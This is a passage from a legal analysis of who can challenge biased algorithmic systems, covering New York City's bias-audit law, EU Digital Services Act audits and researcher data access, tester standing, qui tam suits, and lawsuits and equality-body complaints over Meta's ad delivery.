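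Standing is a further obstacle to making a regulator act. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states objected that the federal government was arresting too few people under immigration law. The Supreme Court held that the states had no standing, because a party generally has no legally recognised interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else. Congress can create exceptions, as it did in election law, which lets a person go to court if the Federal Election Commission wrongly dismisses their complaint. The Fair Housing Act gives weaker protection to a tenant who complains to the Department of Housing and Urban Development. The department must investigate, normally within 100 days, but the tenant cannot dictate the result.

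A company under investigation can get into court more easily than the person who complained about it. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), the Supreme Court let the organisation go to federal court to challenge a state attorney general's demand for donors' names before any state judge had enforced it. Sidley's *Supreme Court’s First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options* stresses that the ruling is narrow and depends on the threat to freedom of association. A company that simply wants to keep its error rates private could not rely on the ruling so easily. It can still oppose the demand in state court, whereas the person who complained usually has no say if the attorney general drops the matter.

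In most US discrimination cases, the victim can sue if the regulator doesn't act. A worker must first file a complaint with the EEOC, but can normally demand permission to sue after 180 days. The Texas and Colorado AI laws don't let victims sue over violations of those laws, and neither lets complainants challenge an attorney general's decision not to act. Colorado's attorney general will at least have to report to legislators in January 2028 and January 2029 on how many cases the office has brought and how many companies it has given time to fix a violation. That duty expires at the beginning of 2030.

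## Do auditors, researchers and testers have standing of their own?

Auditors, researchers and testers usually don't have standing of their own. An expert who compared all 2,000 scores from the training scheme could show that group B had lost about 200 places, but normally couldn't sue in a US federal court because the expert hadn't personally lost a place. European claims against companies usually require either an infringement of the claimant's own rights or a law that lets an organisation sue. The people best placed to detect a statistical harm therefore mostly supply evidence to applicants, organisations and regulators, though a few laws give them narrower claims of their own, such as a right to data.

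### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor of a tool that selects candidates to calculate the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one to get the "impact ratio". If groups A and B were racial categories, group B's ratio in the training scheme would be 30/50, or 0.6. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor compares the share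 of each category that scored above the median.

US agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the score without breaching this law.

The New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) requires that the auditor of a hiring tool have no part in developing or using it and no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Nobody has to send the audit to the city, and the auditor can't make an employer respond to a bad result. The city can go to court over violations, and candidates keep any right to sue that they have under other laws, but the law gives the auditor no right to sue. A published impact ratio of 0.6 could still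 help a rejected candidate start a disparate impact claim.

### What the published audits reveal

For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or is exempt.

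Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and had found 116 by November 2024. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500 had one. Some employers or auditors had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier results.

Gerchick and colleagues note that 96% of the impact ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. But the calculation leaves out the many applicants who do not state their race or sex, so the true ratios may be lower. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8. If it also rejected 20 women who had not stated their sex, the true selection rate for women is 40 in 120, and the ratio falls to 0.67.

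Auditors may also pool data from several employers. If a tool favours white applicants at one company and favours Black applicants equally strongly at another company of the same size, the combined ratio could be a perfect 1.0. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass their audits and still discriminate by race and role.

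### Enforcement of Local Law 144

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer instead.

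Outside researchers made the review possible. Its 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. But all 32 had published an audit, so the review could not catch an employer that had published none. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. It declined to investigate all the potential violations, to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, and Local Law 144 gives the researchers no way to force it to do so.

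The department may now do more. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

### Audits of large online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors a stronger position. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce risks from its recommendation systems. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises.

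The auditor must give an overall opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must recommend changes, and the company has one month to adopt a report in which it explains how it will carry them out or why it will not. The company sends the audit to the European Commission and a national regulator, and publishes a version that may omit confidential information.

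If the company ignores an auditor, the auditor can give another negative opinion the following year but cannot sue. The Commission can investigate and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### Can a researcher sue for data?

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers their own right to request data from large platforms. Those at research organisations can apply to a national regulator for access to internal data. Platforms must also give qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit bodies, direct access to public data, such as how often users share a post. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, including threats to elections and fundamental rights.

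Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit, wanted X's public data to study the German election of February 2025. X refused, and DRI sued. On 6 February a Berlin court ordered X to provide unrestricted access (Holznagel, 2025, *Berlin court rules on Art. 40(12) DSA*). In May, after hearing both sides, the court lifted the order because the matter was not urgent enough for an interim ruling. But it accepted that DRI could rely on the DSA to demand the data, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. It also accepted that a German court could hear the case, although X's European company is in Ireland.

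DRI sought data from X again before Hungary's election of 12 April 2026. EU DisinfoLab notes that the Commission had recently found X in breach of the DSA, but DRI needed the data before the vote. On 17 February the Berlin Court of Appeal ordered X to provide it, with immediate effect (Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research*, 2026). Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the order gave DRI access without quota limits until 30 June. Hausfeld, a law firm that represented DRI, presents the ruling in *Data access under the DSA* as recognising a right that researchers can enforce themselves.

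The refusal infringed DRI's own right to the data, so DRI did not have to show that X's algorithms had harmed it, but for the same reason it won only the data. Even if the data had shown that X was distorting the election debate, DRI would have needed a different legal basis to make X change its system. Article 40 also does not apply to employers, landlords or lenders, so a researcher could not use it to demand the scores from the training scheme.

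### Researchers who feared prosecution

Christian Sandvig and several other US academics wanted to test whether job websites discriminate by race and sex. They planned to create accounts for invented people, which the sites' terms of service prohibited. They sued the government in 2016 because they feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking.

In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), Judge John Bates held that researchers challenging the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act had standing and could pursue one claim, that the Act violated their freedom of speech. The researchers planned a specific act that prosecutors might treat as a crime, so their injury was more definite than that of the plaintiffs in *Laird v. Tatum*, who objected to the existence of army surveillance.

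Two years later, in *Sandvig v. Barr* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), Bates held that breaking a website's terms is not by itself a crime under the Act. This helped the researchers but left nothing to decide, so he dismissed the case. The ruling does not bind other courts, and Engadget's *Court finds algorithm bias studies don't violate US anti-hacking law* (2020) points out that a website might still sue a researcher for breaking its terms. The researchers had standing only to protect their research, so if they had found bias, they would still have needed a job seeker to challenge it.

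### People who apply only to test

US courts have long accepted that people can expose themselves to discrimination in order to sue over it. In *Evers v. Dwyer* (1958), a Black man in Memphis sat at the front of a segregated city bus and got off when police threatened to arrest him. The Supreme Court let him sue even though he may have boarded only to bring a case. The Court applied the same idea to Sylvia Coleman, the housing tester in *Havens*. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), the Seventh Circuit let testers sue who had applied for jobs they did not intend to take.

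Deborah Laufer, a disabled tester, looked for hotels whose websites did not describe their accessible features in the detail that federal rules require. She filed about 600 lawsuits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court’s first opinion of the term dismisses hotel disability ‘tester’ case* (2023). One was against a hotel in Maine where she had no plans to book a room.

The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether Laufer had standing in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023), but she dropped her suits before it ruled. The Court unanimously declared the case moot and set aside the lower court's decision in her favour (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Dismisses ADA Tester Standing Suit as Moot*). The appeals courts still disagree about whether testers like her have standing. Justice Thomas would have ruled against her. The Federalist Society's *ADA Testers Can Keep Testing for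 Now* reports that he called monitoring compliance "a function of a Government official, not a private person" whose own rights are not at issue. He thought *Havens* was different because the Fair Housing Act expressly protects people from false information.

A tester of AI systems therefore has the strongest case for standing when the law gives her a personal right and the system has violated it. For example, a Black tester could rely on *Havens* if a landlord's chatbot told her that an apartment was taken but told a white tester that it was available. Someone who searched employers' websites for missing bias audits would be closer to Laufer's position, and her case would be even weaker because Local Law 144 gives her no cause of action.

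### Synthetic applications

Software can be tested without human testers. A researcher could send the training scheme 1,000 pairs of invented applications that are identical except for signs of group membership. If the system always gives the same answer to the same application, but selects one application in a pair and rejects the other, the signs of group membership must have caused the rejection. None of the 700 real applicants can prove that so easily, but the rejected application was invented, so the test didn't reject a real person.

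The researcher might argue that she was the real applicant and that the system turned her down because of her apparent race. The employer would reply that she lost nothing and that it did not discriminate against her. *Havens* does not settle this, since the landlord's staff lied to Coleman, a Black woman, because of her own race. A chatbot's false answer would make a somewhat better case, because a real person receives it even if the account is fictitious.

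A real applicant can avoid the problem by running the test herself. According to the EEOC's complaint against iTutorGroup, the company rejected a woman, then offered her an interview when she reapplied with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details. The rejection was a personal injury, and the interview offer was strong evidence of its cause.

### Protection for insiders

Employees and contractors often know about test results that outsiders never see. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Article 87 has applied since August 2026, well before most of the high-risk duties that an insider might report on take effect.

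The directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including freelancers and contractors' staff, so it probably covers a paid auditor. An academic who tests a system from outside has no such protection. Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They can report it to an authority without first telling the company, and a confidentiality clause cannot stop them if they reasonably believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach.

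The authority must follow up on a whistleblower's report and normally tell her within three months what it has done or plans to do. Someone who complains under Article 85 has neither guarantee. If the company dismisses or demotes the whistleblower, she can sue, and the company must prove that it had another reason. But her claim covers only her own treatment, so she cannot use it to ask a court to correct the AI system.

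### Suing on the government's behalf

In a *qui tam* suit, a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps a share of any money recovered. The main US law allowing these suits is the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the federal government. The person who sues, called a relator, files the complaint confidentially so that the Justice Department can investigate and decide whether to take over the case. The relator usually receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the department takes over and 25% to 30% if it does not.

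In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), a former employee accused a state agency of overstating its staff's hours to obtain federal grants. The Supreme Court held that he had standing because Congress had in effect assigned him part of the government's claim. The prospect of a reward did not give him standing, because someone who had bet on the result would have a similar interest.

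The False Claims Act can already apply to some AI systems. If a company sold a hiring tool to a federal agency and lied about having tested it for bias, an employee or outside expert who knew about the lie could sue, provided it mattered to the agency's decision to pay. But the Act protects public money, so it would not cover a private employer that used the same tool without federal funds.

To cover AI harms more widely, legislators would have to give the government a claim for money and let private people bring it. Local Law 144 already sets penalties, and an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe up to $546,500, at $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 364. If the city let private people sue for the penalties and keep 30%, a researcher who proved the violation could receive about $164,000. But an employer that published an impact ratio of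 0.6 would still owe nothing, so the law would also need a penalty for unjustified bias.

A federal version might face constitutional objections. The government had lost money in *Stevens*, whereas a biased hiring tool harms applicants rather than the government. But the Court also said that a breach of federal law itself injures the government, which suggests that Congress could assign a claim for penalties alone. In 2024, a federal judge in Florida held that the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions are unconstitutional because relators exercise government power without a proper appointment. The relator and the government appealed. A state could avoid the Article III problem by sending these cases to its own courts.

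Legislators would also have to decide how to treat published research. The False Claims Act generally blocks a suit based on allegations already reported in the news media, unless the person suing was the original source. A similar rule for AI would work for an employee who had seen a hidden test result, but it could exclude a researcher who had pieced together a violation from press reports.

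## What happens when the same harm is taken to different forums?

A landlord who advertises an apartment on Facebook can ask the platform to show the advertisement only to certain people. The platform's software then decides which of those people see it, even if the landlord chose everyone in the city. Either step can leave out people of one age, sex or race. Since 2018, people and organisations have challenged such advertising in US federal and state courts and before equality bodies in Europe. Their complaints are similar enough that comparing them shows how much depends on the forum.

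### Targeting and delivery

The Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025) against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes the two steps of showing an advertisement. In targeting, the advertiser and Meta decide who is eligible to see it, for example by location or interests. In delivery, Meta alone chooses among the eligible users. Whenever someone scrolls to an advertising space, Meta's software holds an instant auction among the advertisements that person is eligible to see. An advertisement can beat a higher bid if the software predicts that the user will find it relevant.

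In 2019, researchers from two universities and the non-profit group Upturn bought job advertisements on Facebook and set the same target audience for all of them. The actual audience was 90% male for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi jobs. The researchers concluded that Facebook's software probably analysed the content of each advertisement and chose who would see it before any user had reacted.

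People excluded from an advertisement's audience do not see it, and Facebook's option for explaining why a user is seeing an advertisement appears only on advertisements the user has received. Even someone who learns about a biased campaign can prove little about her own case, because most eligible users never see any given advertisement. Suppose a neutral system would have shown an advertisement to 3% of users over 50, and an age limit cuts that to zero. By the formula used for the training scheme, the chance that the limit kept the advertisement from any particular user over 50 is only 3%.

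### Two plaintiffs in federal court

In 2018 and early 2019, Neuhtah Opiotennione, then 55, was looking for a home to rent around Washington, D.C. Several property managers were advertising apartments there to Facebook users aged 50 or younger. She never saw the advertisements, and in 2019 she bought a home instead. After learning about the age limit, she brought a class action against the managers in a federal court in Maryland, which dismissed it for lack of standing.

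The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, agreed on 4 March 2025. Judge Rushing (2025) pointed out in *Neuhtah Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* that millions of people, including many under 50, had not seen the advertisements. Opiotennione argued that she had lost the chance younger people had to see them. The court accepted that discrimination can be an injury in itself, but only if it affects the plaintiff personally, and it found nothing to distinguish her from everyone else over 50.

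Opiotennione relied on the Jacksonville case, in which the Supreme Court treated the loss of equal footing as an injury. Rushing replied that Jacksonville's policy had barred contractors from competing for certain work. Sylvia Coleman, the tester in *Havens*, had asked about apartments and received a false answer. Opiotennione had not asked the managers for anything, and her only search for their apartments was scrolling through her Facebook feed.

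She also said that she had lost information and the chance to rent. The court answered that anyone could get the same information from the managers' websites, and considered it speculative that she would have seen the advertisements without the age limit. The managers had also chosen their audience by other criteria, such as an interest in pets or luxury goods, and Facebook's algorithm had then selected from that audience. Because the algorithm also affected who saw the advertisements, it was harder for her to trace her loss to the managers, even though they had set the age limit.

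In *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), the Ninth Circuit had let a similar case continue. Vargas and a friend of a different race had searched for housing on Facebook Marketplace at the same time with the same criteria, and the friend received ads that Vargas did not. Rushing distinguished the case because Vargas had asked for something and Facebook had allegedly treated her differently in response.

The distinction favours people who already suspect discrimination and know how to test for it. Two friends can compare the results of identical searches, but comparing their feeds would show much less, because the software fills every feed differently anyway. The Ninth Circuit's decision is also unpublished, so it does not bind other judges.

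The Supreme Court said in *Spokeo* that an injury can be personal even if many people share it, so Rushing's point about the millions of other people is not decisive. A stronger objection is that there was no request. Derek Mobley and the other applicants who sued Workday had applied for jobs, but people cannot apply for a home they have never heard of. A system that hides an opportunity may therefore be harder to challenge than one that openly rejects applicants.

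### A California court and the same kind of claim

In 2020, a federal judge in California dismissed a separate case Opiotennione had brought against Facebook over advertisements for financial services, because she had not shown an injury. Three years later, in *Liapes v. Facebook*, a California state appeals court allowed a similar claim to proceed. Samantha Liapes alleged that the company had kept insurance advertisements from her because of her age and sex.

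Liapes relied on the Unruh Civil Rights Act, the state statute that the blind patients used against Labcorp. It forbids businesses from discriminating between customers. At that stage, the court said, it was enough that she used Facebook, was interested in insurance and alleged that the platform had withheld advertisements from her for a discriminatory reason. She did not have to show that she had asked an insurer for a policy.

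The Unruh Act generally requires intentional discrimination, though. Liapes could meet this requirement because she alleged that Facebook itself used people's age and sex to decide who would see the advertisements. Someone who could show only that apparently neutral software produced unequal results would have a much weaker claim.

### *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in a District of Columbia court in February 2025. It alleges that Meta's delivery software steers for-profit college advertisements towards Black users and public college ones towards white users. The group says for-profit colleges often charge high fees and leave students with more debt than other colleges do.

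Its main evidence is a 2024 study in which researchers bought pairs of ads, one for a for-profit college and one for a similar public college, and ran both at the same time for the same audience. Differences in who was online or what other advertisers bid would have affected both ads, so they could not explain why one reached relatively more Black users. The study did not show which user would otherwise have received which ad.

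The District's consumer statute lets a public interest organisation sue for consumers without an injury of its own, so the group did not need that information for standing. Meta argued that the group had not identified a consumer or class of consumers who could bring the claim themselves. Judge Yvonne Williams held that "Black Facebook and Instagram users in the District of Columbia" was specific enough (Superior Court of the District of Columbia, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, 24 July 2025).

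Meta also objected that the group had not said how many of these users, if any, had received the for-profit advertisements, or how many had then attended such colleges and done badly. Williams replied that this concerned the merits, not standing. A federal judge following *Opiotennione* would probably have wanted the group to identify at least one person the steering had affected.

Williams accepted that the alleged steering could be both a disparate impact under the District's Human Rights Act and a deceptive trade practice, since Meta told users it chose advertisements for their relevance. She also rejected Meta's defence under Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for other people's content, because the alleged harm came from Meta's choice of audience and not from anything the colleges had written.

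Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, argues that average preferences cannot justify steering individuals by race. Brody, who used to lead the legal team that developed the case, relies on *Henderson v. United States* (1950), in which the Supreme Court rejected low demand from Black passengers as a reason for segregating railway dining cars. The argument answers Meta's claim that it only shows people what is relevant to them well, but it would not have solved Opiotennione's standing problem, because Elmer Henderson had gone to the dining car and the railway had failed to serve him.

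Williams ordered Meta to respond to the complaint by 14 August 2025. The case was still pending when Brody wrote about it that November, and no ruling on whether Meta discriminated has been reported since.

### The federal government's settlement

Private lawsuits had already changed Facebook's targeting rules. In March 2019, the company settled several cases over housing, job and credit advertisements, including cases brought by the National Fair Housing Alliance and the American Civil Liberties Union (Eidelson and Frier, 2019, *Facebook to Block Discriminatory Ads in 'Historic' Legal Accord*). Meta's *Ads and Commerce* page says the age range for housing, job and financial advertisements is now generally fixed at 18 to 65 and over. Today, an advertiser could not normally set the age limit that excluded Opiotennione.

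The government also challenged how Facebook delivered advertisements. A housing official had opened a complaint in August 2018 without waiting for a tenant to come forward. The government later tested the system with 150 housing advertisements, some for a town that was 60% Black and the rest for one that was 90% white. Although the eligible users were similar in income, age, sex and location, Facebook showed the advertisements for the mainly white town disproportionately to white users and those for the mainly Black town disproportionately to Black users.

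The Justice Department sued Meta and settled the case on the same day in June 2022. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta admitted no wrongdoing, paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a "variance reduction system". Users received no compensation.

The system compares the people eligible to see a housing advertisement with those who see it. If women account for half of the eligible audience but only 30% of the views, it adjusts delivery to narrow the gap. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles, estimates race from surnames and locations, and uses these data only for measurements across groups. An outside reviewer checked every four months whether Meta had met the agreed targets. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements.

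*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) identifies weaknesses in the settlement's terms. The targets are based on views rather than people. If 1,000 men each see an apartment advertisement once and 250 women each see it four times, both sexes have 1,000 views, but four times as many men have seen it. The settlement also lets Meta reduce a disparity by showing an advertisement to fewer people overall, and lets it apply the system only to small advertisers. Upturn (2025) adds that the settlement covers only race and sex, and omits some advertisements for economic opportunities.

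Court oversight lasted until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Since then, the settlement has not required Meta to keep the system or pay for the reviewer. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded only small edits to Meta's page on housing, job and financial advertisements between 28 June and 1 August. But that page covers ad targeting, so it does not show whether Meta still corrects delivery.

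While it was in force, the settlement barred the government from suing Meta over the same allegations. The government could now bring a new case if the disparities returned, but it has told its agencies to give disparate impact a low priority. A tenant could sue privately under the Fair Housing Act, but she would first have to find out that the software had kept an advertisement from her.

### Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France

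Global Witness, a London campaign group, tested job advertisements on Facebook in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, South Africa and the UK. Facebook's software showed advertisements for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women. According to a CNN report carried by KVIA, the investigation led to four complaints by Dutch and French organisations.

In the Netherlands, the complainant was Bureau Clara Wichmann, a women's rights foundation. Dutch law lets such an organisation request an opinion from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights without naming a woman who missed out on a job. On 18 February 2025, the institute found that Meta had indirectly discriminated on grounds of sex (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights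 body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports the institute's finding that the algorithm reinforced stereotypes by mainly showing women "typically female professions".

The institute reasoned that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. As in the Deliveroo case, the burden of proof had shifted to the company, so Bureau Clara Wichmann did not have to explain how the software made each choice. But the institute's opinions do not bind the parties, so the foundation would have to go to court for an enforceable order. It could try to do so under the Dutch law on collective actions.

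France's rights ombudsperson, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Two women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, had complained with Global Witness's help. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reports that the ombudsperson gave Meta three months to make sure it displayed job advertisements without discrimination. Meta rejected the decision, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The Défenseur des droits can publish a special report if a company ignores its recommendations, and can give its views to a court, but it cannot fine the company or order it to change its software.

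### The complaints to UK regulators

In September 2021, Global Witness complained about Facebook to the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office. In its British test, 96% of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics were men, and 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women. No finding by either regulator has been reported.

The Commission could have investigated without an identified victim, but it did not have to. Global Witness had no mandate from Facebook users, so it could do no more than raise its concerns with the ICO.

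### How much of the difference comes from standing?

*Opiotennione* and *Equal Rights Center* give the clearest comparison, because both plaintiffs relied on the District of Columbia's Human Rights Act and its consumer statute. In *Opiotennione*, the federal court never decided whether the property managers had broken those laws. In *Equal Rights Center*, the local court let an organisation proceed on behalf of a whole class of users. The outcomes differed mainly because of standing, although Opiotennione sued advertisers over targeting by age, while the Equal Rights Center sued the platform over delivery by race. A housing group had originally joined Opiotennione's suit but dropped its claim, which it might have been able to continue in a District court under the consumer statute.

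*Vargas* and *Opiotennione* applied the same constitutional test, so the different results depended on the facts, especially Vargas's search. The California court accepted a less direct injury for standing than the Fourth Circuit did, but Liapes also needed a different cause of action, under a statute that covered insurance advertisements and discrimination by age and sex.

Other differences come from substantive law. The Fair Housing Act does not cover age, so the government, which needs no injury of its own to sue, could not have used it to help Opiotennione. The Act does not cover college advertisements either. In Europe, the rule on the burden of proof helped the complainants once the equality bodies had accepted their cases. Meta could still reject the French decision, despite the strong test results, because the equality bodies have limited powers.

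| Forum | Claimant | Proof of personal loss required | Outcome | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Circuit | Woman over 50 | Yes, a personal denial of housing or information | No standing | None |
| Ninth Circuit | Woman who compared searches with a friend | Yes, but the comparison was enough at first | Case could continue | None at that stage |
| California appeals court | Facebook user | She had to allege that Facebook withheld advertisements from her | Case could continue | None at that stage |
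| District of Columbia court | Civil rights group | No | Case could continue | None so far |
| US government | Justice Department | No | Settlement without admission | Changes to delivery until June 2026 and a $115,054 penalty |
| Netherlands Institute for Human Rights | Women's rights foundation | No | Indirect discrimination found | Non-binding opinion |
| French Défenseur des droits | Two women's organisations | No | Indirect discrimination found | Non-binding recommendation to change the system |
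| UK regulators | Global Witness | No | No finding reported | None |

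## Does wider standing lead to better oversight?

Letting more people and organisations sue improves oversight only if they challenge harms that now go unchallenged and their cases change how companies and public bodies use AI. Most research so far describes who challenges AI systems under the existing rules.

### Who sues now

Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, studied written opinions by US federal judges from 2006 to April 2026. They searched a government archive for the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" and kept opinions that used them in the first ten pages. One researcher read all 727 results and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, which left 559. In 217 of those, AI was only a tool of litigation, as when someone used it to write a court filing. The plaintiffs in the other 342 were:

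| Plaintiff | Opinions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, including class actions | 150 | 44% |
| Companies | 138 | 40% |
| Investors and shareholders | 23 | 7% |
| Government bodies | 21 | 6% |
| Others, including non-profits | 10 | 3% |

Companies sued mostly over intellectual property. Class actions accounted for 37 opinions, of which 25 involved consumer protection statutes and 16 involved privacy claims. Only 22 opinions were about discrimination or equity, including rulings in Derek Mobley's case against Workday and Neuhtah Opiotennione's case over housing advertisements.

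Yu and colleagues compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and harms. Discrimination, misrepresentation and unequal performance between groups made up 147 incidents, about 15% of the total. The 22 opinions are about 4% of the 559, or 6% of the 342. This suggests that discrimination by AI systems is less likely than other AI harms to lead to a federal court opinion. But only one person matched the database's categories to the legal ones, and reported incidents may not reflect how common each harm is.

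The search could also miss disputes over a rental score or benefits formula that the judge called an "algorithm". It did not cover state courts or cases that settled before a judge wrote an opinion. The language model GPT-5 labelled most of the opinions, using categories the researchers had developed by hand. Its labels for the topic of a dispute closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 50.

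Yu and colleagues conclude that which cases reach a decision depends less on where AI causes harm than on which harms existing law recognises. The barriers they name include standing, the immunity of online platforms under Section 230, and arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. They did not count how many claims each barrier defeated, so their figures cannot show how many more discrimination cases wider standing would allow.

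### What happens when people challenge a system

Pi and colleagues selected 43 disputes in which people used protests, complaints, boycotts or lawsuits to make specific demands of those responsible for an AI system. Public interest groups took part in 31 of these disputes, and people affected by the system took part in 26. Affected people acted without a group, a union or a regulator in only two.

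The researchers coded 16 of the disputes as ending with the organisation abandoning the system or project, and five as ending with a technical repair. Only seven ended with affected people receiving compensation or getting back what they had lost. Six disputes had a symbolic result or none, and the rest led to changes in policy or are still going on.

Pi and colleagues looked for prominent, well-documented disputes and took some of them from earlier research on organisations that had dropped an algorithm, so these figures are not success rates. One of the 16 abandoned projects was a planned data centre in Missouri.

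The quickest results often came without a court ruling. Stanford University dropped an algorithm for allocating Covid vaccines after its staff protested, and a US eating disorder charity shut down a chatbot that had given harmful answers. In both cases the harm was obvious, one organisation was clearly responsible, and it had an easy alternative.

People who have standing and win their case may still be unable to make the state act on the result. In Idaho, people with disabilities sued over their care budgets in 2012, won, and in 2017 obtained a settlement that required the state to replace its budget formula. In March 2025 the court found the state's health department in contempt because it had still not done everything it had agreed to, and the work remained unfinished in 2026.

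### Where standing is already wide

People who rely on EU data protection law do not have to show that a breach harmed them, unless they want compensation. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2025), in *Mapping data protection legal mobilization before the CJEU*, examined who has taken advantage of this. They reviewed 78 CJEU data protection judgments from 2014 to 2023 and classified 25 as attempts to achieve change beyond the individual case.

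Individuals brought 12 of the 25 cases. Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb, brought three of them. Only one case concerned people the paper classes as marginalised. They were asylum seekers in the Netherlands who wanted to see the reasoning behind decisions on their residence permits.

The paper calls this record successful but "elitist". It also says collective litigation is missing, although the 25 cases include the first Meta ruling, in which a German federation sued without naming any users. None of the cases was brought by a large group claiming together for a shared loss. The closest example came from Bulgaria, where hackers published data from the tax agency's computers about more than six million people. Several hundred of those people sued, and the one whose case reached the CJEU was claiming about €510.

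The study covers only one court, and some of the cases predate the GDPR. It counts an individual's case only if the judgment had a wider impact, so the 25 cases leave out attempts that achieved little. Still, the results suggest that generous standing rules alone do not bring poorer or less organised groups to court, because a claimant also needs money and expert lawyers.

None of these three studies shows what effect a change in standing rules would have, so the case for wider standing rests largely on argument. Showing this would require comparing similar disputes before and after a change, or in two places that differ in little except their standing rules.

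### Whether private claimants would take over the government's work

The majority in *TransUnion* worried that Congress could turn private plaintiffs into general enforcers of the law, which is the executive's job. Beske (2026), in *Article III's Constraints on the Legislative Power*, replies that the Court applied *Lujan*, a different kind of case in which private people had sued the government over how it enforced a statute. In *TransUnion*, Sergio Ramirez wanted compensation from a company that had mishandled his own file, not action by any official, and deciding such disputes is the ordinary work of courts.

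Beske also points to *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski*, which the Court decided a few months before *TransUnion*. College police had stopped a student from handing out religious leaflets. The Court let him sue for nominal damages, a token sum for someone who does not prove a loss. It thus treated the violation of a constitutional right as an injury in itself, but in *TransUnion* it required proof of actual harm for rights that Congress had created.

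In Beske's view, the practical drawback is that Congress can no longer use private claims for damages to prevent harm. A 2003 statute meant to prevent identity theft forbids shops to print more than the last five digits of a customer's card number on a receipt, and lets customers claim up to $1,000 for a violation. Since *TransUnion*, nearly every federal court has refused to hear these claims, because a customer who has only received the receipt has lost nothing yet. The FTC can still enforce the statute but has little chance of finding out what a shop prints.

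The comparison with AI works only in part. A customer who sees the digits on her receipt knows something the regulator does not. A job applicant usually cannot see her score, but a regulator can demand the records. Private claims would add most to oversight where outsiders can see the breach, for example if an employer admits to using a hiring tool but has not published the bias audit that New York City requires.

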